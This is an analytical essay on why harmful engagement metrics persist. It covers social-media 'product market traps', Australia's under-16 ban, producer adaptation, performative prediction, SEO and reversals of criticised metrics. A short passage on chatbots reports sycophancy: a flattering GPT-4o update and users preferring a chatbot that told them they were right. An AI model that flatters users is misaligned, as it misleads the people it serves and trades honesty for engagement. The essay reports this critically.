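The same logic can determine which service people join in the first place. In a 1989 paper, the economist W. Brian Arthur analysed competition between technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them. In his model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and some prefer technology A while others prefer B. Suppose a person's own taste is worth 5 and each existing user adds 1 (invented figures). At first people follow their tastes. But if A gets more than five users ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A, and so will everyone after them. The outcome can depend on who happened to arrive early, and the winner need not be the technology that would have served people best.

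A social network that grew quickly by optimising for engagement could therefore keep its lead over a calmer rival that people would prefer if the two were the same size.

The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak's rival layout, which its supporters considered much faster, came too late to displace it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor, since the American navy's favourable test was badly designed and a later government test found little reason to retrain typists. They also argued that somebody can usually profit by organising a switch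 to a much better standard. An employer, for example, could have retrained its own typists and kept the gains.

To show that users are stuck with a bad product, researchers need evidence that the users would be better off if they all left. The fact that everyone uses the product is not enough.

### The price of leaving alone and leaving together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (American Economic Review, December 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this evidence among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

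The researchers first asked each user for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to people whose stated price it met, so exaggerating could not raise the payment but could make a student miss an offer they would have liked. They then asked for each user's price if all participating students at the same university were also being offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much each user would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all the participating students, including themselves, deactivate.

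Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a summary for policymakers, give these results for users:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

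The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since TikTok is worth less with fewer people on it. The change of sign in the third row is more surprising, because the average user wanted $55 to give up TikTok alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to give it up.

Economists usually measure consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, by comparing using the product with not using it. They assume that people who don't use it are unaffected by it. Let *u*(1) be the value of using TikTok while others use it, and *u*(0) the value of staying off while others use it, both compared with a world where nobody has it. Then:

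usual surplus = *u*(1) − *u*(0)

surplus from the product's existence = *u*(1)

The two are equal if *u*(0) is zero. But the experiment puts *u*(1) at −24 and the usual surplus at 55, so *u*(0) must be −79. In other words, TikTok leaves the average user $24 worse off, but being the one person without it would leave them $79 worse off. They keep using it to avoid the larger loss, and the usual measure counts this as a benefit of $55. For Instagram the corresponding figures are −6 and −53. (This subtraction treats the deactivation on campus as if it removed the platform altogether. It would not, because students also have friends elsewhere.)

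Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Unlike the example of the 11 friends, it doesn't require a better rival, because people can be trapped in a product they would be happy to see disappear without a replacement.

Non-users' answers support this account. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83 per cent would pay something for the others to stop. Including non-users raises the average amount people would pay for everyone to leave from $24 to $43 for TikTok, and from $6 to $9 for Instagram. The researchers also asked people why they used a platform they wished did not exist. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent of such Instagram users and 40 per cent of such TikTok users.

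### How far to trust the prices

The samples were small and selective. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in a draft of the same paper, report final samples of 291 users and 304 non-users for TikTok, and 230 users and 25 non-users for Instagram. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users had agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 42 per cent said they didn't want to be without their account while their friends were still there. The study therefore probably under-represented the people who would find it hardest to leave alone, and the true price of leaving alone may be higher than it found. It is less clear how these people would have priced leaving together.

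Students are also unusually exposed to this kind of pressure, because they live among people their own age who use the same apps. A 50-year-old who watches cooking videos on TikTok may not care whether the neighbours do. The researchers acknowledge that the amounts probably differ in other groups.

Another objection is that students may have been expressing disapproval of social media or technology companies. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. People still placed a large positive value on these apps even when everyone was to lose them, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them. This makes it unlikely that the wording of the questions produced the result. But students might still have been expressing a dislike of social media in particular, which they could feel without being harmed by it.

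The prices also don't always match what people say when asked directly. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60 per cent put a negative value on it in the experiment. For Instagram, the figure was higher for the direct question, at 57 per cent, than for the experiment, at 46 per cent. One possible reason for the TikTok gap is that a month off with everyone else on campus may appeal to people who wouldn't want to lose TikTok for good. The share of active users who would rather the platform didn't exist is therefore between a third and three-fifths, depending on the platform and the question.

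People may also overestimate how bad it is to leave without their friends. In the 2020 study of people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks, most of the participants' friends stayed, yet the participants ended up slightly happier. If missing out were as bad as students expect, they should have felt worse. Bursztyn and colleagues allow in their 2023 draft that misperceptions may explain some of the fear. An exaggerated fear still keeps people on a platform, but a month away might correct it, whereas real exclusion would last as long as their friends stayed.

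Finally, Leonardo Bursztyn has a financial interest in the idea, because he founded and runs Nomo, a company that encourages groups of people to take time away from social media together. His interest is a reason to want independent replications, but Nomo is also the kind of business that Liebowitz and Margolis would expect somebody to start if many people wanted to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues say it is an open question whether such services will be widely adopted.

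### What a company can do with users who stay

If people lose something by staying away, a company can increase demand by making them lose more, without improving its product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and that X shows them only part of a thread. Notifications can have a similar effect if a company selects the ones people would most regret missing. Harm to non-users, and the resulting pressure to join, isn't limited to social media. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Non-User Externalities*, surveyed 25 product markets and found that it was common.

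Network effects also make engagement a worse guide to what people want. A count of daily visits doesn't distinguish people who come to avoid exclusion from people who come for pleasure, so a company that optimises for visits may increase fear of exclusion as readily as pleasure.

However, network effects explain why users stay better than they explain why the company keeps a harmful metric. If people stay because their friends are there, they will probably also stay if the company makes its ranking less divisive or sends fewer notifications. They may spend less time on it, as Facebook users did when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, and that costs advertising revenue. But they are unlikely to leave for a rival, which makes dropping the metric less risky, so the company must have some other reason for keeping it.

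### Australia's minimum age

A law could in principle make everyone leave at once, which individuals can't do. Bursztyn and Sunstein make this argument in an article about Australia. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children who keep using the platforms face no penalty.

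Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to regulator figures cited in Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?*, but children's use of the platforms fell only slightly. The regulator's evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, since children can watch many videos without an account or borrow someone else's. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a separate study of 408 adolescents by the University of Newcastle in Australia, which found that more than 85 per cent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

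In *Why Bans Fail* (2026), Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues tried to explain this with the logic of collective exit. They surveyed 507 Australian teenagers in March and April 2026. Among those aged 14 and 15, 63.8 per cent had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 per cent of those aged 16 to 18, whom the law doesn't cover. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older one, about 27 per cent of them were obeying the ban (1 − 63.8/87.1).

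The researchers then asked another 328 teenagers what share of their peers would have to stay off before they would too. Those under the ban answered 68 per cent on average, but thought that only 30 per cent were staying off. From the spread of answers, the researchers calculated that compliance would be stable only at about 15 per cent. At 27 per cent, some of the teenagers who are staying off want a larger share of their peers to do the same. When they go back, the share falls, which gives others a reason to go back too.

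The share of teenagers obeying the ban fell, as predicted. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that it was down to about 5 per cent two months later. That is well below 15 per cent, so either the stated thresholds were too low or something else was also drawing teenagers back.

Weak enforcement may also explain why children still have accounts. In eSafety's survey, the most common reason children gave for still having one was that the platform had not asked their age (50.2 per cent). A further 18.2 per cent said a platform had got their age wrong. Nobody had made these children leave, so they didn't have to weigh leaving alone against leaving together. Social pressure and weak enforcement can also reinforce each other, since every account that a platform fails to remove gives other teenagers a reason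 to come back.

The pressure showed some signs of easing. The share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent in the eSafety survey, and fewer parents felt they had to allow what other parents allowed. But 44 per cent of the teenagers whom Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed thought that people who obeyed the ban were less popular, and only 5 per cent thought they were more popular.

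It is also doubtful that most teenagers want a collective exit. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an American survey in which 72.5 per cent of parents would prefer their child to live in a world without social media, but only 31.9 per cent of the teenagers agreed. A ban takes away something the other two-thirds want to keep, so they have a reason to evade it even if all their friends obey. Australia is therefore a poor test of whether people who feel trapped would be happier if everyone left. It is a better test of whether a government can produce a collective exit by fining companies, and so far the Australian government mostly hasn't. Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026, according to Insights. The first eSafety survey since then is due in November and December.

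### Leaving for a rival

Moving to another service should be easier than giving up social media, and easier still when others move too. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues tested this in January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025). They asked 900 young American users how much they would need to be paid to give up another app for four weeks under different scenarios. If they had to leave TikTok while others stayed, the share who valued Instagram more exceeded the share who valued it less by 13.9 percentage points. If the ban removed everyone from TikTok, the difference was 48.1 points. For Snapchat, which people mainly use to message friends, the difference was about zero if others stayed on TikTok and 14.8 points under a ban.

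But a collective exit may not take people away from engagement-driven feeds. The same paper describes a challenge in which more than 800 University of Chicago students limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut from these two apps, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. The challenge had no control group, so other factors may have contributed to the increase.

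The movement away from X shows that people don't need a law to leave together. After Elon Musk bought X, then called Twitter, in 2022, groups of users moved to Mastodon, Bluesky and Meta's Threads. A person mostly needs the people they follow to move, so a few hundred researchers in one field can go together while X remains large. The rivals also made it easier to go first. Threads let people sign up with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people there, and Bluesky's users made lists that let newcomers follow dozens of accounts at once.

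Many people who joined a rival kept their X account. They avoid the drop from 10 to 2 in the example because they keep their old contacts while the new network grows, but X loses only some of their time. Much of the movement was also a reaction to Musk and his politics, so it is weak evidence that people would organise the same way against a ranking metric, which is harder to see and to dislike.

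Politics can also split a network. Brazil blocked X for several weeks in 2024, and *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026) reports that politically engaged users responded very differently depending on which side they supported. If one side leaves and the other stays, people with friends on both sides have to use two services or lose touch with some of them.

### What interoperability could change

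Interoperability means that people on different services can reach each other, as people with different email providers can. In the example of the 11 friends, the first person to move would keep all 10 units of value from their friends. That person would get 10 + 4 − 2 = 12, so nobody would have to wait for anyone else to move.

Partial interoperability might not be enough. Suppose only private messages pass between the services, and these messages make up half the value of each online friendship. The first user to move would get 5 + 4 − 2 = 7, less than 10. With these figures, more than 80 per cent of the value would have to carry over before moving alone was worthwhile. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services, such as WhatsApp, to exchange messages with rivals that ask, but it has no such requirement for social media feeds. In the United States,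 the ACCESS Act would require online communication services to interoperate. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, and earlier versions failed, according to Bursztyn and colleagues.

Interoperability would most help people who like the network but dislike the ranking, since a rival could show them the same friends' posts in a different order. Making the existing company offer a choice of feeds would also help them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires an alternative that isn't based on profiling, so users can avoid the ranking and stay connected to their friends. Neither measure does much for the students who would pay for TikTok to disappear from campus, because the videos and the conversations about them would still be there. Bursztyn and colleagues also doubt that dividing the market among more platforms would alone free people from the trap.

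### Why chatbots are different

Network effects explain very little about why sycophancy persists in ChatGPT. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister gets much the same answer whether it has a thousand other users or 800 million. If they dislike the flattery, they can try a competitor the same evening without persuading anyone to join them, and many people already use several chatbots. Users do have weaker reasons to stay, since a large user base gives a company more feedback to train on, colleagues may share instructions written for one model, and anyone who switches loses the chatbot's memory of them. But none of these requires a user's friends to switch at the same time.

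A harmful metric can persist even when users can easily leave. OpenAI's users can leave more easily than Facebook's, and the company withdrew its April 2025 update within days. But when competition from Google increased that December, Altman responded by asking for better use of the user signals that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Users who can easily leave put pressure on a company to offer what they will choose, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people preferred the chatbot that told them they were right.

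## The view that creators and publishers have rebuilt around the metric

Many creators and publishers earn their living from what platforms such as YouTube and Facebook show users. Even if every user would welcome a better ranking, at first it could only rearrange videos and articles made to do well under the old one.

### How producers adapt

Suppose a video creator can spend $1,000 a week on either one researched documentary or ten quick reaction videos (the figures are invented). At first, a documentary earns $1,500 and ten reaction videos earn $1,200. The platform then starts ranking videos by number of comments. A documentary now earns $900 and ten reaction videos earn $2,000, so a creator who keeps making documentaries goes from a profit of $500 a week to a loss of $100 a week.

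Creators rarely know the exact formula, so they infer what it favours from what does well, and they may be wrong. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) reviews studies in which creators came to believe that recommendation systems favour provocative posts and posts with many comments. Some changed their work accordingly or asked their audience to reply, and some thought that even toxic comments might help.

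Producers then invest in the content that the metric rewards. A studio that expects reaction videos to keep paying hires fast presenters instead of researchers. Documentary makers who can't or won't switch run out of money and leave. The platform can restore the old formula in an afternoon, but if it had 50 documentary makers before the change and has 10 left, it will at first have only those 10 to draw on.

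An A/B test would probably make the restored formula look worse than it is. The test group would get the same stock of videos as everyone else, and no studio will rehire its researchers for 1 per cent of the audience. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a possible small example. A platform redesigned its video thumbnails and launched the new format in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but the platform's key metrics rose after each launch. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format once it was live, although feedback within the recommendation system could also explain the rise.

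Creators who hired staff to make reaction videos will lose money if the platform corrects its ranking. Their loss is a reversal cost only if it also harms the platform, for example because users find less to watch or popular creators leave for a rival.

Rewarding creators with attention can also be useful to a platform. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that shows some videos to people who don't value them enough to justify the time. The larger audience gives creators a reason to improve their videos, which benefits the people who value them most. If the platform stopped recommending videos so widely, the quality of what its keenest viewers see might therefore fall.

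### Performative prediction

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a world that doesn't react to the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens when it does. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

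Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, and ℓ for its loss, a measure of error. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this model produces. A company that keeps retraining on recent data will settle at a stable model, if it settles at all. That model may not be optimal, because each round of retraining compares the candidates only on data that the current model produced.

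Suppose that when the bank predicts a default risk of *f*, the true risk becomes 0.7 + 0.2(*f* − 0.5). This is a version of an example that Perdomo and colleagues give with a biased coin:

- Retraining moves the prediction from 0.70 to 0.74, 0.748 and finally 0.75, where the average squared error is 0.1875.
- The best prediction is 0.833, where the average squared error is 0.1833.

The higher prediction has a lower error because it pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. It is "optimal" by the bank's measure of error, but may be worse for the borrowers.

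The gap here is small, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that retraining can also settle at the worst possible model. Their construction can be applied to a platform that gives researched work a weight *w* between 0 and 1 in its ranking. Creators respond by producing an amount *q* = 0.75*w*, and the platform's benefit is *wq* − *w*²/2, where the second term is the loss from displacing more popular posts.

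When the weight *w* is 1, *q* is 0.75 and the benefit is 0.25. An analyst who treats *q* as fixed will find that lowering *w* to 0.75 should raise the benefit to 0.28. When the platform does this, creators cut *q* to 0.56 and the benefit falls to 0.14. The analyst now finds that *w* should be 0.56, and repeating the process drives *w*, *q* and the benefit towards zero. Each change looks like an improvement given the data available at the time. To avoid this, the platform would have to estimate how creators will respond before it changes the weight.

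However, this framework does not imply that the platform is stuck. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of when a company uses it, so if the platform set *w* back to 1, *q* would return to 0.75 at once.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption and let the response also depend on the current state of the population. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) writes their rule as

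D*ₜ*₊₁ = T(D*ₜ*, *h*)

where *h* is the model in use and T determines how the present data turn into the next data. Suppose that *q* has fallen to zero, the platform restores *w* = 1, and creators close half of the gap to 0.75 each quarter. The platform's benefit is −0.5 in the first quarter, −0.125 in the second and 0.06 in the third, and it recovers its early losses in the sixth. If creators close only a tenth of the gap each quarter, the platform loses for 11 quarters, or nearly three years, before it has its first gain. How long a correction hurts therefore depends largely on how fast producers adapt back.

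Dependence on the past does not always trap a company. Brown and colleagues find conditions under which retraining still converges near an optimal model. They also consider groups that adapt at different speeds because some have more information and resources. A large publisher, for example, has more of both than a lone blogger. A later paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of models, so the general theory is compatible with both quick and slow recovery. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes judging a model by its long-term loss, a standard that suits such cases. By that standard, the platform should restore *w* = 1 whether recovery is quick or slow, provided it can wait.

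### Why costlier tricks can lower quality

Performative prediction takes the response of creators as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, derive it from the creators' incentives. In their model each creator makes one post and chooses both its quality, *q*, and its level of gaming tricks, *g*, such as clickbait or provocation. In a simple version:

engagement = *q* + *g*

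user's benefit = *q* − *g*/*t* + α

creator's cost = *q* + γ*g*

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of a post that took no effort, and γ is the cost of a unit of tricks, which is less than the cost of a unit of quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging post that is still worth the user's time, and the creator of that post earns 1.

When *t* is 1 and α is 0, a user is on the point of leaving once the level of tricks, *g*, equals the level of quality, *q*. Tricks are an easier way to raise engagement than quality, so creators add them up to that point. To use more tricks, a creator must also add quality to compensate.

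If tricks are free, a creator who spends 1 can put all of it into quality, so *q* and *g* are both 1. If a unit of tricks costs 0.5, the same creator has to split the money between quality and tricks, and *q* + 0.5*q* = 1 gives a *q* of 0.67, which is a third lower. In equilibrium, spending varies between creators, and when two compete, the same rise in the cost of tricks lowers the average quality of the posts users see from 0.67 to 0.44.

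Immorlica and colleagues prove this result for users who all have the same tolerance for tricks. They conclude that a platform may improve quality by publishing its formula, since creators would no longer spend effort working out how to game it. If they are right, a platform that keeps its metric but makes the tricks harder may get worse posts.

In the example, quality falls when tricks take more effort, but users are no worse off. Their benefit, *q* − *g*, stays at zero because creators also use fewer tricks. Users lose out mainly because the platform ranks by engagement at all. If a post made with no effort has some value (α is above zero), users who share the same tolerance would be better off with random recommendations, because competition for engagement uses up some or all of that value.

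The model also gives the platform a reason to change its metric. Once creators have adapted, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, but not when users are alike. In practice, a platform can't observe quality directly and would have to rely on something like occasional user ratings.

Immorlica and colleagues checked the model against a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated tweets in their feeds by how angry the author seemed. In the engagement-based feed, angrier tweets tended to have more likes, though the correlation was weak (0.13). The researchers treated likes as a sign of quality and anger as a trick, so this fits their prediction that quality and trickery rise together. But people may like a tweet because it is angry, in which case the correlation is weak evidence about quality.

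In this model, creators choose afresh under whatever rule the platform sets. This explains why they adapt to a bad metric, but not why they would be slow to abandon their tricks under a better one.

### Documents rewritten to suit a ranking

Publishers now also adapt to AI search tools, which answer a question by drawing on a few sources. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated many publishers doing this repeatedly. The simulation used 20 queries in each of six areas, including shopping, news and debate, with 5 to 10 documents per query. In each of 20 rounds, a language model ranked the documents. A statistical model then picked the five features that best distinguished the top tenth, from a list of 25 including length, readability and the number of quotations. Another language model rewrote about 29 per cent of the remaining documents to match the winners on those features. Every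 five rounds, a third language model, from a different company, judged the documents' quality.

At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better. The correlation between resemblance and quality then fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. For general web queries it fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which the documents moved towards randomly chosen features. In that version the correlation rose by 0.001 in shopping, compared with a fall of 0.047 in the main simulation, and fell by 0.036 in news, compared with 0.104. Most of the change therefore seems to come from rewriting documents to rank higher, rather than from repeated rewriting in itself.

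The ranking became less informative about the quality of the documents, but the documents did not generally get worse. Their quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in shopping. This supports the claim that producers can weaken a ranking by learning what it favours, but not the further claim that a corrected ranking would have less good material to choose from. The simulation was unlikely to show such a decline, though, because the rewriting model had instructions to preserve the facts, and publishers could not sack reporters or go out of business.

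*CHASE* doesn't test a return to an earlier rule, because the ranking model stayed the same throughout. Researchers could extend the simulation by switching to a different ranking model after 20 rounds, switching back later and counting how many rounds the documents take to recover.

### A recommender that kept learning

A recommendation system can prolong the effects of a change even if no creator does anything differently. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment from spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, it added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. Each user got at most one boosted reminder.

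The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. The campaign increased use between 1 and 5 in the morning by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, rather than sending people to bed. After the platform removed the bonus, the first group still used the app more at night than the second. On a weekly measure, the difference was 13.8 per cent during the campaign and 3.6 per cent eight weeks later. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks.

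Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating some people's interest in celebrity videos and related material. It rarely showed them such videos, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign provided new data, and its recommendations changed. Over the next eight weeks, games made up 4.07 per cent of the videos recommended to these users, compared with 3.92 per cent in the comparison group, a relative difference of about 4 per cent. Viewing of live broadcasts, which this ranking did not control, didn't change.

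The researchers inferred this mechanism from what the platform recommended and what people watched. Habit may also have played a part, since habits take weeks to fade. Luo and colleagues reply that people acting from habit would keep watching what they already watched, but the mix of recommendations shifted across dozens of categories. However, a habit could also change what people watch, since someone used to being awake at three in the morning may want different videos at that hour.

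This experiment comes closer than *CHASE* to testing a return to an earlier rule, because the platform restored its old scoring formula. Use did not immediately return to its old level. But the formula relied on a model that had kept learning, so restoring it did not bring back the old system. A company that wanted to undo a change more fully could return to a saved copy of the model or exclude the data collected since the change. The experiment covered only users and the recommender, so it provides no evidence on how quickly creators adapt back.

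### Search-engine optimisation

Search-engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of designing web pages to rank higher in search results, is probably the most developed example of a trade built around a ranking. Early search engines such as AltaVista, launched in 1995, relied heavily on how well the words on a page matched the query. This was a reasonable sign of relevance until website owners began writing their pages to match popular searches. Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, recount how owners stuffed pages with popular search terms, sometimes in text that visitors couldn't see.

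In the late 1990s Google began to rely mainly on links to rank pages. Its PageRank formula scored a page by how many other pages linked to it and how important those pages were. Links were harder to fake than the words on a page, because site owners don't control what other people link to. But some owners then arranged links to their own pages, a practice that search engines prohibit.

*Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites an estimate that the SEO industry is worth $80 billion, and a study in which at least 58 per cent of more than 250,000 search results came from optimised pages. Companies such as Ahrefs sell estimates of how much traffic a site gets from its positions on Google. Not all of this work is harmful, since Google publishes guidance on what it looks for, and making a page work well on a phone also helps readers. But *The enshittification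 of online search?* (2025) notes that SEO has also encouraged publishers to care more about rank than content.

Search engines moved from ranking pages by their words to ranking them by links, and Google has revised its ranking many times since, including a major change in 2011. This counts against the view that adaptation makes a metric hard to change, because so much money is invested in the existing ranking that search is a likely place to see the effect. The revisions hurt particular websites, but they also create work for SEO firms, which have little reason to defend an old metric because their main skill is finding out what ranks well after each change.

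SEO makes it difficult to keep any metric close to its goal. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) gives some indirect evidence of this. It compared results for the same searches in October 2023 and March 2024, and on average only 35.7 per cent of the pages in the first set appeared in the second. During the study Google completed three broad updates to its ranking and two aimed at spam, but the average quality of the sites in the results changed little. The study was about warnings on unreliable search results and did not measure optimisation, so producers' adaptation is only one possible reason the updates made so little difference. The average may also hide improvements for some searches.

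### The turn to video

Between about 2015 and 2018, many online publishers moved money and staff from writing to video, largely to reach people on Facebook. Facebook was promoting video in its News Feed and paying some publishers to broadcast live. In 2017, MTV News, the Fox Sports website and Mic, a news site for young adults, laid off writers or editors as they turned towards video.

Part of the evidence for this demand was wrong. In September 2016 Facebook admitted that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching a video. It had divided the total viewing time by only the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, leaving out those who scrolled past sooner. For example, if 60 people watch for 20 seconds and 40 leave after one second, the true average is 12.4 seconds, but Facebook's method gives 20.7. It is unclear how many publishers relied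 on this figure. Advertisers paid more to appear with video than with text, so some publishers would probably have moved to video anyway.

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to discourage passive viewing, and publishers could no longer count on the site for an audience. Mic laid off most of its staff that November, and its owners sold what was left. A publisher like this could not simply return to its earlier journalism, because it had dismissed many of the people who produced that work.

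Producers who turned to video to suit Facebook's metric lost heavily, but their losses did not stop Facebook from changing the metric. Facebook could reverse course because publishers bore most of the losses, and each of them depended on Facebook much more than Facebook depended on any one of them. BuzzFeed's complaints did not make Facebook restore the old ranking either.

### Whether producers adapt back

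Sceptics reply that producers who adapted to a bad metric within months can adapt to a better one just as fast. Scarcity should help. In the documentary example, the 10 remaining makers would at first share an audience that used to support 50, so each might earn more than $1,500 a week, which would attract others.

There is good evidence that producers can adapt to a new metric quickly. Some YouTube creators lengthened their videos within months of its switch to watch time. There is much less evidence on how quickly producers can change back. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues filtered toxic content from users' feeds, those users' own posts became less toxic within weeks. This suggests that ordinary users can change quickly, but they had no staff to rehire and no income at stake. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the same group of professional producers adapts to a metric and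 then changes back.

How quickly producers can change back probably depends on what they changed. A creator can drop a misleading thumbnail today and make a shorter video next week, but a newspaper that has dismissed its investigative reporters has to find the money and people to replace them, then wait months for their first stories. Rebuilding the team is likely to take much longer than the single round of redundancies that removed it. The sceptics are more likely to be right about headlines, length and tone than about work that requires experienced staff.

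Publishers also have to believe that the new rule will last. An editor who replaced writers with a video team in 2016, and saw Facebook change its ranking less than two years later, has good reason to wait before hiring for the next ranking. If many publishers wait, the corrected ranking will look disappointing for longer, and the platform may conclude that the correction was a mistake. A platform could reduce this risk by announcing the change early and guaranteeing payments for the kind of work it wants, as Facebook once did for live video.

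## The opposing view: harmful metrics are dropped when someone decides to drop them

People who doubt that harmful metrics become entrenched think companies could correct a harmful ranking whenever they chose. They accept that doing so would cost money, but regard this as an ordinary business expense.

### The argument at its strongest

If a feed annoys people, some use it less or try a rival, and the company loses money until it fixes the feed. Companies also adjust their ranking systems constantly. In January 2019, YouTube said that it had made hundreds of changes to improve its recommendations in the previous year. When such a company keeps a criticised metric, sceptics conclude that users have accepted a trade-off or that nobody with the authority has yet decided to drop it.

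The argument works best for harms that customers notice themselves. But someone whose feed shows only opinions they already hold may think the feed is excellent. Sceptics reply that outsiders notice such harms, and that journalists and politicians then put pressure on the company. Some harms may go unnoticed, or nobody may trace them to the metric. Those could last indefinitely, but they aren't harms that persist after people find them.

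A more serious difficulty is that the view can explain any outcome, because whenever a company keeps a harmful metric, one can say that nobody has decided to drop it yet. To be testable, the view has to predict what happens after a decision. Companies that decide to drop a metric should be able to do so quickly, with small or temporary losses. It would count against the view if companies often decided to drop a metric, tried, and went back to it because they were losing too much.

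### A record of reversals

The table lists eight cases in which an organisation changed or dropped a criticised metric, or a practice built on one, without a direct order. The dates in the second column are approximate, because outsiders rarely learn when managers first knew of a harm.

| Metric or practice | Harm known | Change | Replacement | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: clicks and views | 2011 | March 2012 | Watch time, with clicks still counted | Views fell by about 20% |
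| YouTube: watch time | Unclear | About 2016 | Watch time adjusted by satisfaction surveys | Not published |
| YouTube: recommending "borderline" videos | By early 2018 | January 2019 | Same system, with these videos demoted | Not published |
| Google: ranking that favoured low-quality pages | By 2010 | February 2011 | Revised ranking that also estimated a site's quality | Fell mainly on the demoted sites |
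| Instagram: public like counts | Before 2019 | Test in 2019, option in 2021 | Users may hide the counts | Not published in full |
| Wells Fargo: sales targets | By 2013 | Autumn 2016 | Targets based on customer service | Fewer new accounts |
| OpenAI: SWE-bench Verified | Early 2026 | February 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | Comparison with earlier scores |
| OpenAI: SWE-bench Pro | By July 2026 | July 2026 | None named | Comparison with earlier scores |

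OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 and its retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 also belong on the sceptics' side.

In most of these cases, the organisation made the change quickly once it had decided to. Wells Fargo is the clearest example. Newspapers had described the pressure on its branch staff by 2013, and the bank could have announced an end to its sales targets then, but it kept them for about three more years. In September 2016 regulators fined it over the unauthorised accounts, and within days it announced that it would end the targets.

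But saying that nobody had decided to end the targets doesn't explain why Wells Fargo waited three years. For years the bank had presented the number of products it sold to each household to investors as a sign of its success, so ending the targets earlier would have meant giving up a figure that supported its share price. By the autumn of 2016 the scandal had already damaged that figure. Someone who believes in entrenchment can say that the revenue tied to the metric caused the delay, and that the fines changed whether the targets were worth keeping.

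Google's change is better evidence for the sceptics. By 2010, people were complaining that its results were full of "content farms", sites that published large numbers of cheap articles written to match popular searches. In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote them, using a model based partly on human judgements of a site's quality. Many of these sites carried Google's adverts, so the change threatened some of its own income. But Google risked little, because searchers would click on other pages instead, and many of those carried its adverts too.

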